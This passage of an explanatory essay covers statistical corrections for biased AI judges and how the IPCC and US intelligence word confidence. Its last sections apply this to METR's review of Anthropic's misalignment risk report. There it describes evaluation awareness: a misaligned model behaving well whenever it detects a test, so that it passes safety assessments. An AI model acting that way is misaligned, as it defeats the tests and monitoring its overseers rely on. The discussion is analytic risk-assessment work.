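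In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the score and both error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that estimated error rates separately for verdicts at different confidence levels lowered it by up to about 30%. Both gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

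### Which answers people should grade

Because the two error rates contribute unequally to the variance, the human labels need not be split equally either. Lee and colleagues recommend a split of roughly

wrong answers / correct answers = (1 / pass rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

They suggest first labeling about ten correct and ten wrong answers to get rough error rates, then using the formula to allocate the remaining labels. In the worked example, the ratio of wrong to correct answers is 0.85 × 1.73, or about 1.5, so 200 labels should cover about 119 wrong answers and 81 correct ones. This narrows the interval only slightly, from ±11.1 points to ±10.6. The formula is an approximation for nearly perfect judges. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives an exact version, which allocates 139 labels to wrong answers and 61 to correct ones and would narrow the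 interval to ±10.5 points.

In practice, nobody knows which answers are correct until people grade them. If 40% are correct, people would have to grade about 250 random answers to find 100 correct ones. A random sample of 200 would contain about 120 wrong and 80 correct answers, almost exactly the recommended split, so there would be no reason to search for either kind. At a true accuracy of 90%, however, the formula gives a target of about 50 wrong answers, and finding them would take about 500 gradings.

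If people are going to grade 200 random answers anyway, they can estimate the accuracy from those grades alone. In the example, this would be more precise than correcting the judge's score. The human grades would give 40% plus or minus 6.8 points, while the corrected score would have a margin of 10.6 points, or 9.3 if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers.

Lee and colleagues derive when the correction does better than human grading alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and the threshold is higher when the evaluated model's accuracy is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this requirement, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another collection of compared answers, where its verdicts matched people's preferences more often.

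Evidence from newer models is similar. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models judge one another's answers to the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Correcting the judge's pass rate needed fewer human labels than direct grading in only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model. The largest saving was about 31%, when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, and that figure leaves out the extra grading needed to find both correct and incorrect answers. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but the correction would have needed four times as many human labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge can be right that often by accepting nearly everything. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none of the 56 pairings saved labels.

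### One calibration set for several models

The correction is more useful when the human labels already exist. Sensitivity is measured only on correct answers and specificity only on wrong ones, so the calibration set can have a different proportion of correct answers from the test set. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the corrected score stayed unbiased when true accuracy was 50% in the test set and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. A developer could therefore pay for human grading once and reuse the labels for later models, if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

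That condition can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large, the AI judge, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing model with human labels and Gemma as a new one without them. The table gives the results for biology. The corrected figures are medians over resampled data, so the columns do not subtract exactly.

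| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | |
| Judge's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 | |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's labels | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Corrected with each model's own labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |

The judge accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but only three quarters of Gemma's. This made Gemma, the better model, look worse than Qwen, and correcting both scores with Qwen's labels made the error larger. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −49 to −19 points, which excluded the true value of +4.8.

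The reason is simple algebra. If both models share one calibration set, the specificity terms cancel when one corrected score is subtracted from the other:

corrected difference = raw difference / J

For Qwen's labels, J was 0.382, and −12.7 / 0.382 is −33. As long as the judge does better than chance, J is between 0 and 1, so correcting two models' pass rates with the same calibration set can enlarge the difference between them but never reverse it. If the judge put the wrong model ahead, the correction makes that model's lead look bigger.

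Separate calibration sets removed the confident error, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Prediction-powered inference with labels from both models got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, estimating it at about 15 points.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check would have clearly detected a difference in biology but not in mathematics, where J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen in mathematics, yet sharing Qwen's labels put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0. An inconclusive check is therefore weak support for sharing labels, especially when the models are close. The check also requires human labels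 for every model, which offsets part of the labelling work saved by sharing.

### When the human graders are wrong

Lee and colleagues treat the human grades as correct. Without that assumption, "sensitivity" and "specificity" measure only how well the judge agrees with the human graders, and the correction estimates the pass rate those graders would have given. In Afrasyab's medical study, for example, calibrating a judge against the stricter clinician would estimate a different pass rate than calibrating it against the more lenient one, and neither confidence interval would account for the difference between the two clinicians.

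Mistakes that the human graders share with the judge are harder to notice. Suppose the graders in the worked example accept every correct answer but also accept a third of the wrong answers that the judge accepts. They would pass 46% of the answers instead of the true 40%. Measured against their grades, the judge's sensitivity would rise to 0.91 and its specificity to 0.78, and the correction would give 46%, which is six points too high. Agreement between the judge and the graders would still rise from 78% to 84%.

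The way human grading is set up can lead people to make the same mistakes as the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form may have drawn people towards the judge's verdict by displaying it. Hiding the verdict until people have recorded their own grade avoids this problem at no extra cost.

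## An essay comparison in which good agreement hid a false finding

Researchers who use AI judges often skip corrections such as Rogan and Gladen's. Instead, they have people grade a small sample, report that the judge agrees well with those grades, and then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo, who also ran the support-ticket experiment, used real student essays to show how this practice can produce a false finding.

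### Six judges, four topics and 860 essays

The essays come from ELLIPSE, a collection of argumentative essays by American students learning English. Arawjo used 860 of them on four topics: being busy, distance learning, the impact of technology and positive attitudes. Two trained raters had graded every essay from 1 to 5 for language proficiency, and their average grade served as the reference label. Arawjo imagined a researcher who wants to know whether writing quality differs by topic but can't afford to have people grade all the essays.

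This researcher follows the usual advice. Six models from six companies, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, grade every essay after seeing human-graded examples on other topics. The researcher averages their grades, then checks the averages against human grades for 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements as more serious than small ones, is 0.66, which is "substantial agreement" on a widely used scale.

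The researcher then runs a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all 860 scores and checks whether some topics rank higher than chance would explain. The p-value is 0.00019, so if the topics did not differ, a result this extreme would occur about twice in 10,000 studies. Three of the six pairs of topics also differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. For example, essays on distance learning score 0.17 points lower than essays on positive attitudes.

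With the human grades for all 860 essays, the p-value is 0.47. The topics' average human grades range only from 3.06 to 3.15, so the researcher would have published a difference that came from the judges. The case shows that good agreement can hide a false finding, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because Arawjo deliberately chose four topics with nearly equal human grades.

### A bias that differed between topics

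On average, the judges graded essays on being busy 0.15 points higher than the human raters did, and essays on distance learning 0.06 points lower. These errors alone put the two topics 0.21 points apart. If the judges had been equally generous on every topic, their generosity would have cancelled out of the comparison. For any two groups,

difference in judge's scores = real difference + (bias in one group − bias in the other)

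Averaging the six judges did not remove the bias, and grading more essays would not have removed it either.

Such a bias barely affects kappa because 0.15 points is small compared with the usual differences between single essays, but it is large compared with the uncertainty of an average. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average for a topic with about 215 essays, as here, has a standard error of only 0.04 points.

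*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found the same problem in a test of whether pressure leads models to make things up. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. A follow-up prompt either neutrally asked the model to look again or expressed confidence that it knew the answer. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims about the invented subject.

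Across all the prompts Crayton tested, the scorer reached an F1 of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable responses, depending on the prompt. On 300 matched cases, expressing confidence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points when measured with the scorer's labels, but by only 2.3 points with the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. The scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference labels came from another AI model, Mistral Large 3, so the 7 points are an error relative to that model and not to human judgement.

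A bias can also hide a real difference. In a simulated example, Arawjo had a judge compare two versions of an AI writing coach on 60 practice sessions, scored from 0 to 25. The new version was truly 1.5 points better but wrote shorter feedback, and the judge favoured longer feedback. The judge's scores put the new version 0.08 points behind, although the intraclass correlation between those scores and the human grades was 0.83. After a correction based on 15 human-graded sessions, the new version was 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

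### How prediction-powered inference works

The correction in that example is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a few real measurements with many machine predictions. It requires no assumptions about how the machine makes its predictions. For essays, the judge grades all of them and people grade a random subset. The average difference between the human and AI grades on the subset is an estimate of the judge's bias, which the analyst then removes:

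corrected average = judge's average on the other essays + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the subset

The estimate of the bias is itself uncertain, and the variance includes that uncertainty:

variance = (variance of judge's grades) / N + (variance of human grade − judge's grade) / n

Here n is the number of essays people graded, and N is the number only the judge graded. A researcher who subtracted the estimated bias but treated all the adjusted grades as human grades would leave out the second term, which is usually larger.

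If the judge is poor, this correction can be less precise than the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, for the judge's contribution:

corrected average = human average on the subset + λ × (judge's average on the other essays − judge's average on the subset)

The bracket shows whether the subset was unusual. If the judge gives the other essays higher grades than those in the subset, people probably happened to grade a slightly weak sample, so the estimate moves up. With λ at 1 this is the same as the earlier formula, and with λ at 0 it ignores the judge. The most precise estimate comes from

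λ = covariance of human and judge's grades / ((1 + n/N) × variance of judge's grades)

Suppose a topic has 215 essays and people grade 30 of them, giving an average of 3.05. The judge's grades average 3.20 on those 30 and 3.30 on the other 185. Both sets of grades have a standard deviation of 0.6, and their correlation is 0.65.

| Method | Estimated average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | 3.29 | ±0.08 |
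| 30 human grades alone | 3.05 | ±0.21 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 3.15 | ±0.20 |
| Corrected, best λ (0.56) | 3.11 | ±0.17 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest because it doesn't account for the judge's bias. With the best weight, the interval is about a fifth narrower than the one from the human grades.

With only 15 to 50 human grades, the estimate of λ is unreliable too. Arawjo therefore resamples the graded items many times and calculates the share of resamples in which the judge would get a weight of at least one half. The method then moves λ towards that share and widens the interval to allow for the remaining uncertainty.

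### The corrected result for the essays

The Kruskal–Wallis test uses ranks, and an essay's rank depends on all the other essays, so the formula for an average doesn't apply directly. Arawjo instead estimates, for each pair of topics, how often an essay on one topic outscores an essay on the other. Prediction-powered inference can correct these estimates, and the test then combines them.

The corrected p-value is 0.31, and no pair of topics differs significantly. According to Arawjo, the correction barely reduced the largest difference between topics. It mainly showed how uncertain that difference was. A p-value of 0.31 from so few human grades would not by itself show that the topics are equal. The human grades for all 860 essays are better evidence of that.

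Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of 30 essays per topic. The median kappa was 0.63, so most researchers would have felt reassured. The uncorrected test doesn't depend on which essays people grade, so it would have produced the false finding every time. The corrected test was significant in 5.0% of the samples, as expected at the 5% level. In 3.7% of the samples, at least one pair of topics also differed significantly, which would have given the researcher a finding to report.

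Testing only the human-graded essays would also have produced a false finding in 3.7% of the draws, so the researcher could have avoided the mistake by ignoring the judges. The reason to include them is to improve the chance of detecting a real difference.

### Why false findings can increase with agreement

Arawjo also simulated judges with different biases and amounts of random error. The judges graded groups that did not really differ, so ordinary tests at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time. On five-point scales, the rate of false findings was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call "almost perfect" agreement. The rate returned to 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. For continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with the correlation between the judge and the human grades. Percent agreement and Gwet's coefficient were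 no more reliable as indicators of the risk of false findings.

This happens because random error lowers agreement but also makes a bias harder to detect. Suppose two groups of 200 answers have the same average real quality, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The judge grades one group 0.15 too high and the other 0.15 too low. The table shows what happens as the judge's random error grows while its bias stays the same.

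| Standard deviation of random error | Weighted kappa | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 27% |

The most consistent judge is the most likely to mislead, because little random error obscures its bias. On a five-point scale, however, rounding removes a small bias once random error is low enough. A judge with a bias of 0.3 points and almost no random error would round nearly every grade to the correct one.

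Yes-or-no grades behave differently because bias in them produces wrong verdicts, which lower kappa directly. In the simulations, false findings became less common as kappa rose, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. If half the answers deserve a pass, that kappa corresponds to about 90.5% agreement. The remaining 9.5% could all be wrong passes in one group and wrong failures in the other, creating a 19-point gap between the groups' pass rates.

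Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge agrees with the correct grades at a rate r, its bias can usually be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, the judge can therefore reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). For models two percentage points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

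They also prove that a judge can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose the judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions and marks other models by whether their answers match its own. If every model is right wherever the judge is right, the models can differ only on questions the judge got wrong. A model that answers one of these correctly disagrees with the judge and loses a mark, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

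The exact figures in Arawjo's simulations depend on the biases chosen, which reached 0.3 standard deviations. For judges without bias, the false-positive rate stayed at the expected 5% at every level of agreement. The simulations varied bias and random error separately. If judges with less random error also tend to be less biased, high agreement is a better sign in practice than in the simulations.

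Arawjo also tested real judges' scores on data such as app reviews and translations. Depending on the test, 57% to 97% of the uncorrected results were false findings, compared with 4% to 6% after correction. A different model graded each group in these checks, which probably made the biases differ more than they would with a single judge.

### How many human grades a judge saves

Although agreement is poor evidence that a judge's scores are unbiased, it does show how much the judge can add to the human grades. The relevant measure is ρ², the squared correlation between the human and AI grades. With prediction-powered inference, the result is as precise as if people had graded this many items:

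effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / total items))

For the essays, ρ² was 0.42 and each topic had 215 essays on average, of which people had graded 30:

30 / (1 − 0.42 × (1 − 30/215)) = 30 / 0.639 ≈ 47

Combined with the judge's grades, the 30 human grades gave an estimate as precise as 47 human grades alone would have given. The next table shows how this equivalent number changes with ρ² and the number of essays the judge grades.

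| ρ² | 215 essays per topic | Unlimited essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 | 38 |
| 0.42 | 47 | 52 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 133 | 300 |

With a moderately good judge, adding essays soon stops helping much. At a ρ² of 0.42, even a million more would add only five effective labels. Improving agreement helps much more, especially when agreement is already high.

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, or a kappa of about 0.6, and advises against using a judge when ρ² is below 0.2. Whether 0.4 is enough depends on how much work human grading takes. In the essay study, the six judges saved the equivalent of 17 human-graded essays per topic, or 68 in total. Two raters might grade those in a few days, perhaps sooner than a researcher could build and check the panel of judges.

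The correlation also has to match the comparison being made. To compare topics, the analyst should calculate it within each topic, because differences between topics could otherwise inflate it. If two systems answer the same questions, the correlation should measure how well the judge tracks the difference between their answers.

### When the judge is no better than the model

The most capable new models are the hardest to evaluate this way. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many answers it grades. They also show that no other unbiased method can do better using only the judge's verdicts and the same random sample of human labels.

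The result makes sense because a strong model gives few wrong answers, and a useful judge has to find them. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. For example, if the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, then out of 100 answers the model gets about 10 wrong and the judge misjudges about 10. How much the judge helps depends on the kind of mistakes it makes.

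| The judge's mistakes | 100 human labels act like, at most |
|---|---|
| It rejects correct answers only | 180 |
| Half of each kind | 125 |
| It accepts wrong answers only | 100 |

In the last row, the judge passes every answer, so it is right 90% of the time without providing any information.

Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench's paired chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the possible gain was below a factor of two except when the best judges of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, but the same limit applied when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

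The limit is higher when grading is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can increase the effective number of labels up to fourfold. A judge given a reference answer, like those of Verga and colleagues, might achieve this.

### What the correction requires

The people must grade a random sample, chosen separately within each group. If they grade only the easy or suspicious items, the judge's average error on those items may differ from its error on the rest. In Arawjo's simulations, the corrected Kruskal–Wallis test gave false findings in at most 12% of runs in any one scenario with random selection, but in up to 28.5% with non-random selection.

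The human-graded sample must also be separate from the data used to develop the judge. A researcher who reads the disagreements and then rewrites the judge's instructions will probably improve its results on those items more than on others. The estimated bias will then be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns more generally that the predictions must be independent of the data used to correct them.

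Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per group and reports no corrected results for groups with fewer than 15. Perfect agreement on a small sample makes the estimated bias zero, with no apparent uncertainty, but a judge that gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time would match all 30 human grades about one time in five. To account for this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary disagreements per group, one in each direction.

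Finally, prediction-powered inference, like the Rogan–Gladen correction, depends on sound human grades. If the ELLIPSE raters had preferred essays on one topic regardless of quality, the method would have reproduced that preference.

### Choosing between the two corrections

For pass-or-fail grades, an evaluator can use either prediction-powered inference or the Rogan–Gladen correction. Prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to be the same on the human-graded answers as on the rest, while Rogan–Gladen requires only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to match.

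Lee and colleagues show that this matters when the human-graded answers come from an easier or harder test. Their judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of the answers if the model's true accuracy is 50%. If 75% of the answers in an older calibration set are correct, the judge's two kinds of error cancel on that set, so its estimated bias is zero. Prediction-powered inference with λ at 1 then leaves the score at 60%, ten points too high. Lowering λ to 0.5 raises the score to 67.5% because it gives more weight to the older answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct 50%.

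If people grade a random sample of the current answers, prediction-powered inference avoids this problem and is usually more precise. Chen and colleagues study both corrections and derive the conditions under which prediction-powered inference has strictly smaller variance in large samples. In the earlier example, the same judge graded 1,000 answers, people graded another 200, and the true accuracy was 40%.

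| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±10.6 points |
| 200 human grades alone | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±5.7 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is the least precise here because it uses the human grades only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out how many of the 200 answers were correct.

Neither method is reliable if humans graded another model's answers and the judge's error rates differ between the two models, as Mistral Large's did between Gemma and Qwen. An evaluator who has only old grades and doubts that the judge's error rates have stayed the same needs new human grades.

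## How climate assessments and a safety review word agreement and confidence

The corrections for AI judges all start from answers that people have graded, but some expert judgements have no such reference. Nobody can yet observe how much the planet will eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles, or rerun history to count how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe. Experts can only weigh the evidence and describe in words how sure they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has a standard vocabulary for this, with separate ratings for agreement and confidence.

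### From evidence and agreement to confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told authors to start by rating the evidence and agreement for a finding. Evidence is limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement is low, medium or high. Authors then use both ratings to judge their confidence in the finding on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows what they may report for each combination of ratings.

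| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | no specific rule | no specific rule | confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| **Low agreement** | the two ratings only | no specific rule | confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

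Confidence rises towards the top right, but no formula assigns a confidence level to each cell. Two teams with the same ratings may choose different levels, and three cells, including the middle one, have no specific rule. Teams must therefore publish a "traceable account" of how the evidence and agreement led to their conclusion.

Likelihood has its own scale, for the probability that something is true or will happen:

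| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's 2007 assessment also put numbers on confidence, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. That made confidence hard to distinguish from likelihood. IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), which compares the old and new approaches, lists a clearer distinction between the two scales as one aim of the revision. Since then, confidence has had no numerical meaning. Under the guidance, authors also may not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know, because the phrase is for cases where the evidence supports a probability near one half.

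### A finding with both ratings

The IPCC's 2013 volume on physical science, parts of which the website GreenFacts republishes, adopted both scales. One of its main findings concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. The authors made three statements about it:

- It is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence).
- It is extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence).
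- It is very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence).

The additional term "extremely unlikely" means a probability of at most 5%. The evidence, which included temperature records, climate models and studies of ancient climates, supported the broad range but pointed to different central values. The authors therefore reported the range but gave no best estimate, citing the lack of agreement. On the grid, the range belongs near the top right, and any single value would belong lower down.

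The two ratings in the third statement measure different things. The probability of more than 6°C of warming is at most 10%, but the authors were only moderately sure of their basis for that figure. New research could more easily change that figure than the lower limit.

Strictly, the third statement breaks the rules, because Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve likelihood terms for findings with high or very high confidence. But they also urge authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and evidence about such outcomes is often limited. Giving governments the probability with a warning about its basis was more useful than leaving the probability out.

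The 2021 report used the same vocabulary. By then the authors could give a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. They had high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range but still only medium confidence in the upper end.

### When experts share data or models

Confidence depends on evidence as well as agreement, so agreement alone can't establish it. An author using the grid would have to describe the two evaluators who passed the same 40 wrong answers as having high agreement but limited evidence.

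The grid works less well when experts agree because they rely on the same data or methods. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe evidence as most robust when it comes from several independent lines, but they set no such condition for agreement. If twenty papers use one set of temperature readings with an undetected fault, their conclusions will tend to match. An assessment author could count that match twice, as high agreement and as consistent evidence.

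Climate models have the same problem because they often share code and assumptions. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated that 24 models provided as much information as 7.5 to 9 independent ones. Similarly, Kohli's nine AI judges provided about two independent votes. Assessment authors can allow for this overlap when they choose a confidence level, but the grid doesn't require them to, and readers can check whether they did only if the traceable account mentions it.

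Discussion can also create agreement. The guidance warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that authors write down their own assessments of the uncertainty before they talk. The SummEval experts wrote down their ratings before discussing them, so their agreement before they saw one another's scores is also on record.

### Criticism of the two scales

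Much of the 2010 guidance responded to criticism. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, found that the 2007 assessment had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them, and that some statements were too vague to refute. The council recommended traceable accounts, which the new guidance required. Mastrandrea and colleagues also told authors not to make findings so general that they lose their meaning.

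Later critics thought the revision had not gone far enough. Aven and Renn (2015), in *An Evaluation of the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainties in the IPCC Reports on Climate Change*, argued that the guidance defines risk too narrowly and is imprecise about its central concepts. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining Probability with Qualitative Degree-of-Certainty Metrics in Assessment*, objected that the relationship between confidence and likelihood is ambiguous. The same evidence can often support a wide range with high confidence or a narrow range with lower confidence, so a confidence level means little unless readers know which statement it applies to.

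Another difficulty is that authors may omit the confidence level when they give a probability with high or very high confidence. A reader who doesn't know this convention can't tell whether an unqualified "likely" rests on strong evidence or whether the author never considered how strong the evidence was. The IPCC still kept both scales for its next assessment, and I think the climate sensitivity finding justifies that choice because a single scale could not have expressed both the low probability of extreme warming and the weaker basis for that probability.

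### How readers understand the likelihood words

Defined terms help only if readers give them the intended meaning. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw numbers printed in the sentences. People tended to place the probabilities too close to 50%. Their estimates also varied widely, partly according to their views on climate change.

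Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People most often read a statement meant to convey a 95% probability as between 55% and 90%, and one meant to convey less than 5% as between 15% and 45%. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their estimates closer to the definitions than giving them the table did. The pattern was similar across languages, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the misreadings.

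Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers may interpret the same likelihood word differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are. Despite these findings, the IPCC's 2021 summary for policymakers explained its terms in a footnote instead of printing the numbers in each sentence.

### The US intelligence standard

American intelligence analysts follow similar rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It also has seven levels of likelihood, but the ranges differ. "Likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%, so an intelligence analyst would call an event with a probability of 85% "very likely", while an IPCC author would call it "likely".

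The directive separates the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, and it forbids analysts from putting both in the same sentence. The IPCC's "very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence)" would break that rule. An analyst would give the probability first and then describe the quality of the sources in a separate sentence.

A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election shows how agreement and confidence can differ. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency agreed that the Russian government had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances of winning. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgement, but the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. Reporting only that the three agencies agreed would have been accurate, but it would have left out this difference in confidence.

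### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Reviews of AI safety claims can lose the same information. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models, including Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. One section covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

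METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

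These positions are compatible because they concern different claims. A misaligned model poses little catastrophic risk if it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so the risk can be low even if nobody has shown that the model is aligned. The IPCC guidance tells authors to assess certainty in each finding separately when one depends on another. Here that would mean separate ratings for the claim that the models were aligned, the claim that their capabilities were limited, and the overall risk.

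Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. How much that matters depends on how often the methods would miss one. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the risk was high, and the methods never raise a false alarm. If they detect a high risk 90% of the time, failing to find one lowers the chance to about 1%. If they detect it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%.

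Their other concern was Anthropic's monitoring of its models. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version of its report, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that readers of the public report could not have reached.

### How far the capability argument reaches

If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, its developer needs a new safety argument for a more capable successor. Safety that comes from alignment may carry over to a similarly trained successor, though someone would have to check.

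METR's own tests show how hard it is to establish a model's limits. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities, and METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

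These tests don't directly confirm or refute the October judgement, because automating research is different from causing a catastrophe. In reporting them, though, METR states its best guess and the weakness of its evidence separately, as ICD 203 requires of intelligence analysts.

### Whether the lines of evidence are independent

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment and an examination of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

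Several moderately reassuring findings can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose the initial probability of hidden misalignment is 50%, and each finding is three times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. Four independent findings would reduce the probability to about 1%, which is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. If all four depended on the same assumption and were worth only one independent finding, the probability would be 25%, which is "unlikely".

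Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, may weaken the evidence from both the alignment assessment and the record of earlier models. A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it noticed a test could pass the assessment, and earlier models could have earned a good record in the same way. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also acknowledges that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it thinks, which would weaken the argument METR found most persuasive.

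METR's agreement was not independent evidence either, because Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report. They described the review as relatively lightweight. They could find faults in the report's reasoning, but they had no other data that would have revealed an important incident the report omitted. The two organisations' agreement therefore supports the conclusion much less than agreement between two separate investigations would.

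Gyges (2026) had already questioned METR's independence in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Such ties are a stronger reason to discount METR's agreement than its criticisms, because friendship with the people under review is more likely to soften criticism than to produce unfounded criticism.

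### Anthropic's response and the later review

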